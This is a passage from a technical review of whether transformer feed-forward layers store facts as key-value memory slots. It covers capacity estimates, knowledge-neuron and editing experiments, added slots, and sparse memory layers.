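The ten most active slots account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, and for 24% in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Taking the length of each slot's value vector into account when choosing the ten made no difference. If each prediction depended on one slot or a few, ten should capture most of the output.

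Most of the units were hard for a person to interpret. One of the researchers examined 50 slots, 50 autoencoder features and 50 transcoder features without knowing which was which, using the ten texts that activated each most strongly. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the slots, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found a pattern for every slot, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts to count.

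The two methods also rarely find the same directions. Only 5.7% of the slots had a value pointing in nearly the same direction as some transcoder feature (a cosine above 0.9), and 41% had no feature with a cosine above even 0.3. The transcoder may be splitting slots into simpler parts, or it may be producing features that the model doesn't use. Slots are actual parts of the layer, and their sum is exactly the layer's output. They are therefore a sensible unit of analysis, although most have no obvious meaning individually.

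Small groups of slots may be a better unit than single slots. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 slots, far fewer than a layer contains, were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. When a question required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of slots represented individual steps, such as city to state.

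Some of the apparent mixture may also come from how researchers divide up patterns. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much of the mixture arises because a hidden unit generalizes across related patterns. The slot that responds to "press" and to news media could then be detecting one broad pattern. Slots would be easier to understand in that case, but they still would not hold single facts.

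### How many facts a layer can hold

Facts that share slots can outnumber them. The simplest example is a memory made of one d-by-d matrix. We give each of N subjects a random vector e and each answer a random vector u, all of length about 1, and add up one product per fact:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Multiplying W by e₁ returns roughly u₁, plus a little of every other answer's vector, because random vectors are not exactly perpendicular. The model's output is the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with this result. That dot product is about 1 for the correct answer and typically about √N/d in size for a wrong one, and the largest of N wrong ones is about √(2N ln N)/d. Retrieval should therefore work when d² is greater than 2N ln N.

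Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this is the exact limit for large memories with random vectors. Some matrix retrieves every answer when d² is above the limit, and none does when it is below. The plain sum is not quite the best choice, and their proof for it requires d² above 8N ln N. For d = 4,096, the limit allows about 630,000 associations in a matrix with only 4,096 rows, none of which belongs to any particular fact.

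Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, extended this kind of construction to feed-forward layers. They choose the keys at random and give slot i the value

vᵢ = (1/m) Σₓ h(kᵢ · eₓ) u_f(x)

The sum runs over all N subjects x, f(x) is the correct answer for x, and h is a fixed polynomial. Each value is therefore a mixture of the answers for all N subjects, weighted by how the slot's key responds to each subject. Given a subject, the contributions to the correct answer add up across the m slots, while the contributions to other answers largely cancel. Every slot helps store every fact, which makes this the purest form of the weak reading.

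Nichani and colleagues prove that such a layer can store N facts if md exceeds N by a factor that grows only as a power of log N. When they trained small layers instead of constructing them, the number of stored associations also grew in proportion to md, up to a logarithmic factor. The limit of one memory per hidden neuron in Hopfield networks does not apply, because the layer only has to rank the right answer first, not reproduce a stored pattern exactly.

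*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) currently has the best scaling. Its construction, a gated layer without an activation function, stores F facts in a number of weights proportional to F log F. No design with a fixed number of bits per weight can scale better, because picking one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits, so F facts need F log₂ F bits in total.

Garcia and colleagues point out that models with one fact per hidden unit scale worse. If m = 4d, a layer has W = 8d² weights and 4d slots, so it can store F = √(2W) facts at one per slot. Doubling the weights from 134 million to 268 million raises that capacity by a factor of 1.41, compared with 1.93 if capacity grows as W/log W.

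Sharing slots has a cost, which Garcia and colleagues measure with the decoding margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores its closest competitor. In their construction the margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The subtracted term is interference from the other facts. A margin just above zero is enough if the query is exact, but attention delivers a slightly noisy query, and in their experiments transformers could use a layer reliably only when the margin was well above zero. Similar facts also interfere more. If clustered keys and values double the interference relative to the correct signal, the layer needs four times as many weights.

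These proofs show that a layer can hold many more facts than it has slots, but not that language models store facts this way. They mostly assume random vectors, and Garcia and colleagues study constructed layers in one-layer transformers. But in their tests, layers trained by gradient descent needed 6 to 10 times fewer weights than the best constructed layer to store the same number of facts.

### Measured capacity

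Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a work city that followed from the employer. A model could not infer the random facts from anything else it had learned, so Allen-Zhu and Li could use its accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

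Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits.

These models store far more facts than they have slots. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 slots, or 36,864 in total, and about 124 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter and about 50 bits per biography, it can store nearly 5 million biographies. Even if the feed-forward layers held only a tenth of these, they would hold more than ten per slot.

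Later estimates are of the same order. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of GPT-style models on random data and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, required models to recall every fact and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits for all but their smallest datasets.

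#### Where the bits are

The experiments of Basareh and colleagues also show why one can't simply assign these bits to the feed-forward layers. Their largest dataset had 49,920 random facts about 16,640 entities. A one-layer transformer learned all the facts with 19 dimensions and therefore 76 feed-forward slots. That is 657 facts per slot, more than the slots could store. Naming one of 16,640 entities takes about 14 bits, so the dataset contains about 700,000 bits. Outside the embedding table, the model had only 4,617 parameters, which at 32 bits each could hold less than 150,000 bits. At least 79% of the information must therefore have been in the embeddings, which made up 99% of the parameters.

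This fits the selector layers that Ravfogel and colleagues found. They also measured how the smallest sufficient dimension d grew with the number of subjects N. With trainable embeddings, d grew only as log N. When the embeddings were random and fixed, so that the feed-forward layer had to store the facts, d grew roughly as √N with m = 4d. The product md therefore grew roughly in proportion to N, as the theory of Nichani and colleagues predicts.

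Large language models are probably closer to the second case for most facts. They have a fixed vocabulary and build most names from several tokens, so the embedding table doesn't have a row for every person or town. Other layers must supply what the table lacks, but they need not all be feed-forward layers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, models without any feed-forward layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, and Nichani and colleagues found that attention and feed-forward parameters can largely substitute for each other.

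### An estimate of facts per slot

With these reservations, we can estimate how many facts a slot would have to hold if a feed-forward layer stored its share. In a layer with d = 4,096, each slot has 8,192 weights, 4,096 in its key and 4,096 in its value. At 2 bits per weight, a slot holds 16,384 bits, or about 330 to 550 facts at 30 to 50 bits per fact.

Thirty to 50 bits is a high estimate for a single fact. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), all the facts about one person in the biography dataset, not counting the name, total about 47.6 bits. The birth date accounts for 16 of these bits, because there are 67,200 possible dates, and the employer for 8, because there are 263 employers. The table shows the number of facts per slot under different assumptions.

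| Bits per weight | 8 bits per fact | 16 bits per fact | 30 bits per fact | 50 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 exposures) | 1,024 | 512 | 273 | 164 |
| 2 (1,000 exposures) | 2,048 | 1,024 | 546 | 328 |
| 3.6 (random data) | 3,686 | 1,843 | 983 | 590 |

The estimate assumes that a feed-forward weight stores as much as the average parameter, that each fact appeared often enough in training, and that the layer uses its whole capacity for facts. The last assumption is false for real language models, which also use their weights for grammar, style and reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li tested something similar by mixing the biographies with seven times as much useless text. With 100 exposures, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold, from 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. A slot's share would then be 410 bits, still enough for 8 facts of 50 bits or 51 facts of 8 bits. Slots would average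 one 50-bit fact each only if capacity fell to 0.006 bits per weight.

Real facts may also take fewer bits than random ones, because they follow patterns. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, so a model that stores the birthplace needs few extra bits to store the language. This would raise the number of facts per slot. Gating would also raise it, since a gated slot has three vectors instead of two.

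The figure of 330 facts per slot is an average, so each slot need not store its own separate set of 330 facts. If the layer spreads each fact over 100 slots, each slot holds a small part of each of about 33,000 facts. The average is also consistent with a few slots holding one fact each while the rest hold many.

### Dedicated slots for common facts

The best evidence that a slot can store a single item comes from very common patterns. Geva and colleagues found that the layer's top token matched the top token of an individual slot mainly for common words and short passages, with 43% of the matches coming from passages of fewer than five tokens. They suggest that individual slots may "cache" very common patterns, so the layer doesn't need to combine several slots to handle them.

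Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for slots dedicated to well-known people and places. For each of 200 popular entities, they wrote prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They picked the slot whose coefficient at the end of the name was most consistently high. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the chosen slots were in the first six of 28 layers. The slot chosen for Barack Obama ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name too.

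Finding such a slot proves little by itself, because every entity must have some top-ranked slot. Intervening on single slots provides better evidence. Reversing the slot's effect selectively damaged recall about its entity in 131 of the 200 cases, and activating it in a prompt without the name often restored the right answers. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models that Yona and colleagues tested.

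These slots are each dedicated to an entity, though, not to a single fact. The same slot gives access to Obama's spouse, birthplace and profession. It seems to detect who the text is about, and the details could come from its value, from later layers or from both. The key is specific, as the strong reading predicts, but the value serves many facts.

Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 slots per layer, or about 114,000 in its first six layers. That is enough to dedicate a slot to each of the most famous people and places, but not to every person, town, film and company in the training data of a model this size.

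A dedicated slot takes 8,192 weights in the example layer, whereas shared storage at 2 bits per weight needs only 25 weights for a 50-bit fact. But a slot that responds to nothing else avoids interference. Setting aside 1,000 of the layer's 16,384 slots would use 6% of its weights, which could be worthwhile for facts that come up constantly. Nichani and colleagues' lower bound on the loss gives a related reason to favor common facts. When a model can't store every fact, its loss depends on how often the missing ones come up, so it should store the most frequent ones first. Training might therefore produce dedicated slots for the most common items and shared storage for the rest. Yona and colleagues chose only popular entities, so their results can't show whether rare ones lack slots of their own.

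## Can facts be added or changed one slot at a time?

Changing slots tests the view that feed-forward layers act as memory more directly than estimating how much the slots could hold. If a slot is a record, deleting, rewriting or adding one should change one fact and leave the others alone. In ordinary feed-forward layers, deleting and rewriting slots has only partial effects on facts, and similar effects on grammar. Adding slots works better, but only with training that keeps each new slot inactive on other inputs. Layers designed to read a few slots out of a million give the best control, but even there a fact seems to use dozens of slots.

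### Deleting and rewriting knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the slots responsible for individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Their version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 slots each. The facts covered 34 relations, and each relation had about nine differently worded prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.

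They scored each slot by raising its coefficient from zero to its actual value a and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. If P(z) is that probability when the slot's coefficient is z, the score is

a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scores each slot by how much probability the correct answer would lose if that slot alone were set to zero. It keeps the slots that score above a fifth of the maximum on most prompts for the same fact, and calls them knowledge neurons.

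"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified an average of 4.13 slots per fact, which it calls knowledge neurons, mostly in the top layers. We can't take that average as the number of slots a fact needs, because the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

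| Intervention | Knowledge neurons | Comparison slots |
|---|---|---|
| set the coefficients to zero | answer's probability falls 29% | falls 1.5% (slots chosen by coefficient) |
| double the coefficients | rises 31% | falls 1.3% (same slots) |
| rewrite the values: the answer changes | 48.5% of facts | 4.7% (random slots) |
| rewrite the values: the new answer comes first | 34.4% of facts | 0% (random slots) |

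A 29% fall is much less than deletion. For example, it would lower the answer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.36, and the answer could still rank first. The comparison in the first row also favors the knowledge neurons, because the search had already selected slots whose removal lowers the answer's probability.

To rewrite a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word embedding from each value and added eight times the new answer's embedding. This succeeded for about a third of the facts. The same edit failed on random slots, but that is weak evidence that the slots where it succeeded had stored the old answer, because a random slot is probably almost inactive on the prompt and its value hardly matters. A better control would be to rewrite slots that are just as active but have low scores.

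They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the values of 20 slots to zero. Perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on prompts about birthplaces and from 28 to 38 on prompts about citizenship. For other relations it rose by 1–10%. Some slots therefore matter more for one relation than for others, but a relation is a much larger unit than one fact.

### The same search finds grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "those" or "that" before "horses". In BERT, the search found one slot for singular and one for plural. It picked the plural slot for every word pair with "these" or "those", and the singular slot for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

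Setting the plural slot to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns but can also go with a singular one. The slot therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The grammar slots were in the same top layers as the fact slots and about as localized, so the method doesn't identify anything specific to facts.

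The interventions seldom changed the model's choice. The largest effect was a fall in accuracy from 100% to 94.8% on one set of sentence pairs. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, an editing method from 2022 that adds a rank-one matrix to W₂. This moves the values of many slots along one direction, so ROME doesn't edit one slot at a time. It produced the new answer in 96–100% of cases, but the change didn't carry over to related sentences. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After an edit that changed the recommended professional for a toothache to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues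 conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

These two failures are stronger evidence against the claim that the layers hold knowledge than against the claim that they perform lookup, because a literal lookup table would fail in the same ways. A record whose key responds to Canada and whose value is Rome has no effect on a query that contains only Rome. In this case the model also had a correct answer, Italy, competing with the new one. A key that matches "toothache" may also miss "tooth pain". The low success rates are harder to reconcile with a table that has one record per fact.

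### Later deletion tests

Researchers still disagree about what editing shows. Garcia and colleagues cite the editing studies, including the one by Dai and colleagues, as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

Balogh repeated the search there on 20 factual prompts. Eight slots were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas slots that stored facts should differ between prompts about Paris and prompts about Jupiter. Setting the top 20 slots to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these slots push the prediction toward common function words and that the facts arrive through attention.

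The increase is puzzling, because a positive score means that removing the slot alone lowers the probability. Either the slots interact strongly when removed together, or the ranking included slots with negative scores. The result also comes from one layer of a small model. Balogh leaves open whether BERT behaves the same way and accepts that middle layers can promote correct answers.

The best recent evidence for control through a single slot comes from the entity slots that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying the coefficient of the Obama slot by −3 lowered their measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. In another test, they replaced each entity's name with "X", gave that position an average entity vector and activated that entity's slot. The right answer was among the top five tokens for 63% of the questions the model could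 answer with the name present. When they activated another entity's slot instead, the figure was 2%.

Multiplying by −3 is a stronger intervention than deletion because it subtracts three times the value the slot normally adds. The researchers also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the 63% result. Since the slot serves many facts about Obama, changing its coefficient can't correct his birthplace without also affecting what the model says about his spouse.

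### Adding slots to a trained layer

Adding a slot with key k, bias β and value v changes the layer's output to

FF(x) + f(x · k + β)v

With ReLU, the old output stays exactly the same wherever the new slot's score is negative, because the coefficients have no shared total. Under softmax, thousands of added slots would each take some weight from the old ones on every input. Two methods exploit this freedom in the feed-forward layer, with different ways of making the slot:

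| | Kformer | Transformer-Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| Key | a retrieved text, multiplied by a trained matrix | trained to match the query at one mistake |
| Threshold | none | a trained bias |
| Value | the same text, multiplied by another trained matrix | trained to produce the correct answer |
| Lifetime | one question | permanent |

#### Kformer

In *Kformer*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022) added slots to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to give it retrieved text. For each question, a search system finds relevant passages, and the model averages the token embeddings of each passage into one vector. Two trained matrices turn this vector into a key and a value, which the model appends to its top three feed-forward layers. The added slots depend on the question, so they are context slots placed in a feed-forward layer.

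On medical exam questions with four options, Kformer raised accuracy from 27.4% to 30.0%. Putting the passages in the prompt raised it to 29.8%, while adding them as extra slots in self-attention left it at 27.4%. In self-attention the passages competed with the ordinary tokens under one softmax, which may be why they didn't help, but Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation. On questions about everyday social situations, Kformer raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa from 69.3% to 71.1%.

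These are small gains, given that guessing would score 25% on the medical questions. Averaging also discards word order, so a slot made from "Ann sued Bob" is identical to one made from "Bob sued Ann". The experiments measured only accuracy on whole tasks, so they don't show whether adding one slot changes one fact.

#### Transformer-Patcher

In *Transformer-Patcher*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the trained model and adding one slot to its last feed-forward layer for each wrong classification or wrongly generated token. Each new key starts as the query at the mistake divided by that query's squared length, so its initial score on that query is 1. Training then adjusts the key, the bias and the value together.

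The loss has three parts. The first is the model's usual loss on the corrected answer, which shapes the new slot's value. Only the final prediction comes after this slot, so no later layer can cancel the correction. The second part raises the slot's score on the input the model got wrong. The third uses stored queries from 40,000 other examples and lowers the slot's highest scores on them. For GELU the target score is −3, which gives a coefficient of only about −0.004.

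Suppose the query at the mistake is (1, 3) and an unrelated query is (2, 1). The key (0, 1) gives them scores of 3 and 1, so without a threshold the slot would respond to both. A bias of −2 lowers the scores to 1 and −1. After ReLU, the slot adds its value with weight 1 at the mistake and weight 0 for the unrelated query.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a question-answering model with 139 million parameters, correcting its mistakes one after another, with an average of about 139 mistakes per run.

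| Method | Edit succeeds | Works on paraphrases | Earlier edits kept | Accuracy kept on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| added slots | 99.9% | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |
| added slots, no stored queries | 99% | 94% | 21% | 15.4% |
| fine-tuning all weights | 100% | 68% | 43% | 91.0% |

The second row shows that the additive formula alone doesn't keep edits separate. Without the stored queries, the new slots also responded to unrelated inputs, which ruined most of the model's other answers. This lack of selectivity also explains why they scored higher on paraphrases. Training has to make the slots respond only to the question and its rewordings, and slots trained with the stored queries still missed 18% of the paraphrases.

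In a longer run, the original model would have made 2,766 mistakes, but 2,308 edits were enough because some new slots also corrected later mistakes. At the end, 97% of the edits still worked, and the model kept 94.8% of its original test accuracy. Some interference had therefore built up, although the layer had more than doubled in size. The model grew by 4.5%, which corresponds to about 4,000 new slots added to the layer's original 3,072.

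The edits worked best in the last layer, and slots added to the bottom two decoder layers were ineffective. A slot in the last layer can change which word the model produces, but no later layer can use what it adds in further reasoning, so it works more like a correction to the output than a fact the model has learned.

### Layers with a million slots

If adding slots is useful, a model could be built with a very large number of them from the start. In an ordinary layer this takes a lot of computation, because the layer compares every token with every key. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoided most of these comparisons by building each key from two halves. Two lists of 512 half-keys give 512² = 262,144 keys, each with its own value.

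The layer splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list, which takes 1,024 comparisons of half-length vectors. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores. Suppose the half-scores are 5, 3 and 1 in the first list and 4, 1 and 0 in the second, and we want the best two slots. The best two entries in each list give the sums 9, 6, 7 and 4, so the best two slots score 9 and 7.

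This shortcut always finds the two highest-scoring slots. If a slot used a half-key outside the top two of its list, replacing that half with either of the top two would produce two slots with higher scores. The real layer does the same with the top 32, then applies softmax to those 32 slots' scores and ignores the rest. The ignored slots can't affect the output, just like slots with zero coefficients in a ReLU layer.

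Lample and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer in a 12-layer model with such a memory, using four heads that each read 32 slots per token. Perplexity on news text fell from 17.7 to 15.6. An ordinary 24-layer model scored 16.0 and ran about half as fast as the model with the memory. But perplexity doesn't measure whether the extra slots held facts.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, tested models directly on factual questions. They replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one pool of values, and added a gate to the output. The table compares models with a 1.3-billion-parameter base to Llama 2 7B, which was trained with about ten times as much computation.

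| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary feed-forward layers | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| memory, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| memory, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

The first two tests ask factual questions, and PIQA tests physical common sense. A million slots raised the Natural Questions score by three quarters but the PIQA score by less than three points. The mixture-of-experts model, which chooses among several whole feed-forward layers for each token, had slightly more parameters but barely improved on the factual questions. So the improvement depends on how the model accesses its parameters and on how many it has.

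The gains were smaller with a base model of 8 billion parameters. After training on a trillion tokens, a memory with 64 billion parameters raised the score on Natural Questions from 25.2 to 27.1 and on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2, but one of two coding scores fell from 44.2 to 42.2.

Replacing more feed-forward layers with memory layers didn't keep helping. A smaller model predicted the answers to factual questions less well with six memory layers than with the best arrangement of three, although the shared pool was the same size. So ordinary layers must do something that a sparse lookup does not replace, even for factual questions.

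### Updating only the slots a fact uses

A layer that reads few slots should also be easier to update. When a model trains on new facts, it often loses old abilities because both depend on the same weights, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing only the slots that matter for the new fact. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model had one memory layer with a million slots, and each token read 128 of them.

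For each training step, they rank the slots by

(slot's share of all reads in the batch) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that read the slot. With B = 1,000, a slot that every background batch reads gets a score of zero, however often the new fact uses it. A slot with 2% of the reads that appears in only nine background batches gets 0.02 × log(1001/10) = 0.09. Training then changes the values of the 500 highest-ranked slots and nothing else, so all keys stay fixed.

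Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another, using a batch of paraphrases for each, and measured forgetting on Natural Questions. They compared their method with full finetuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing ones.

| Method | Fall in the Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
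| sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. The sparse method used a simpler optimizer, but it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one. Forgetting increased when Lin and colleagues chose slots by how often they were read, without accounting for the background text. Some slots in this layer evidently serve many purposes, even though the layer was designed as a memory.

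Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the model reads both in every paraphrase of a fact and in the question about it. They typically found 100 to 500, so facts don't each have their own slot either. Updating some of these slots was enough to teach the model the fact. Naming the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* took 25 updated slots, and naming the first US-born winner of golf's British Open took 100. At 500 slots per fact, 1,000 facts could require up to 500,000 slot updates in a pool of a million slots. The method therefore seems to work by avoiding slots that the model uses for other text, and doesn't require a separate place for every fact.

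Two studies from 2026 applied the idea to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an existing model without memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced three of the model's feed-forward layers with new memory layers, trained these on general instructions to repair the damage from the replacement, and then taught the model new facts. The model learned quickly with sparse updates, while full finetuning worsened its results on mathematics problems. The study also tried a ranking that favors slots whose use in the batch is surprising compared with the background. This ranking caused slightly more forgetting on TriviaQA than the original one, but worked better on another set of factual questions.

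Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, found that sparse updates raised accuracy on medical exam questions by 2.5 percentage points and kept both measures of forgetting within about one point of the original model. LoRA and full finetuning raised accuracy more but also caused more forgetting. Lin and colleagues' finding of equal learning with much less forgetting may therefore depend on the task or on training the memory layer with the model from the beginning.

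### From sparse layers to ordinary ones

These successes give little support to the memory reading of ordinary layers, because slot-wise updates are possible only when each token uses very few slots. In Lin and colleagues' model, each token reads 128 slots out of a million, or about 0.01%. In the dense model that Geva and colleagues studied, 10–50% of a layer's slots were active at once, so changing one value there affects far more text. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024), which describes another design based on product keys, nonetheless introduces standard feed-forward layers as the part of a transformer that memorizes world knowledge.

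This difference also affects what the slots learn. A training example changes only the values of the slots it activates. In a sparse layer these are few, so unrelated facts can be stored in different slots, whereas in a dense layer many of them are also used for other facts. Goyal and colleagues had to replace trained feed-forward layers with newly trained memory, so their edits provide no evidence about how the original layers stored facts.

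Even the reduction in forgetting has two possible sources, the memory layer and the small number of updated weights. The memory layer alone isn't enough, because full finetuning of the same memory model caused severe forgetting. One could test whether it is necessary by applying the same ranking to an ordinary feed-forward layer and updating the same number of weights. Lin and colleagues' method updates 500 values, which contain 512,000 weights in total. This is equivalent to updating 250 of the 8,192 values in the ordinary layer that their memory replaced. On models without a memory layer, they tested only full finetuning and LoRA, which change weights that every token uses.
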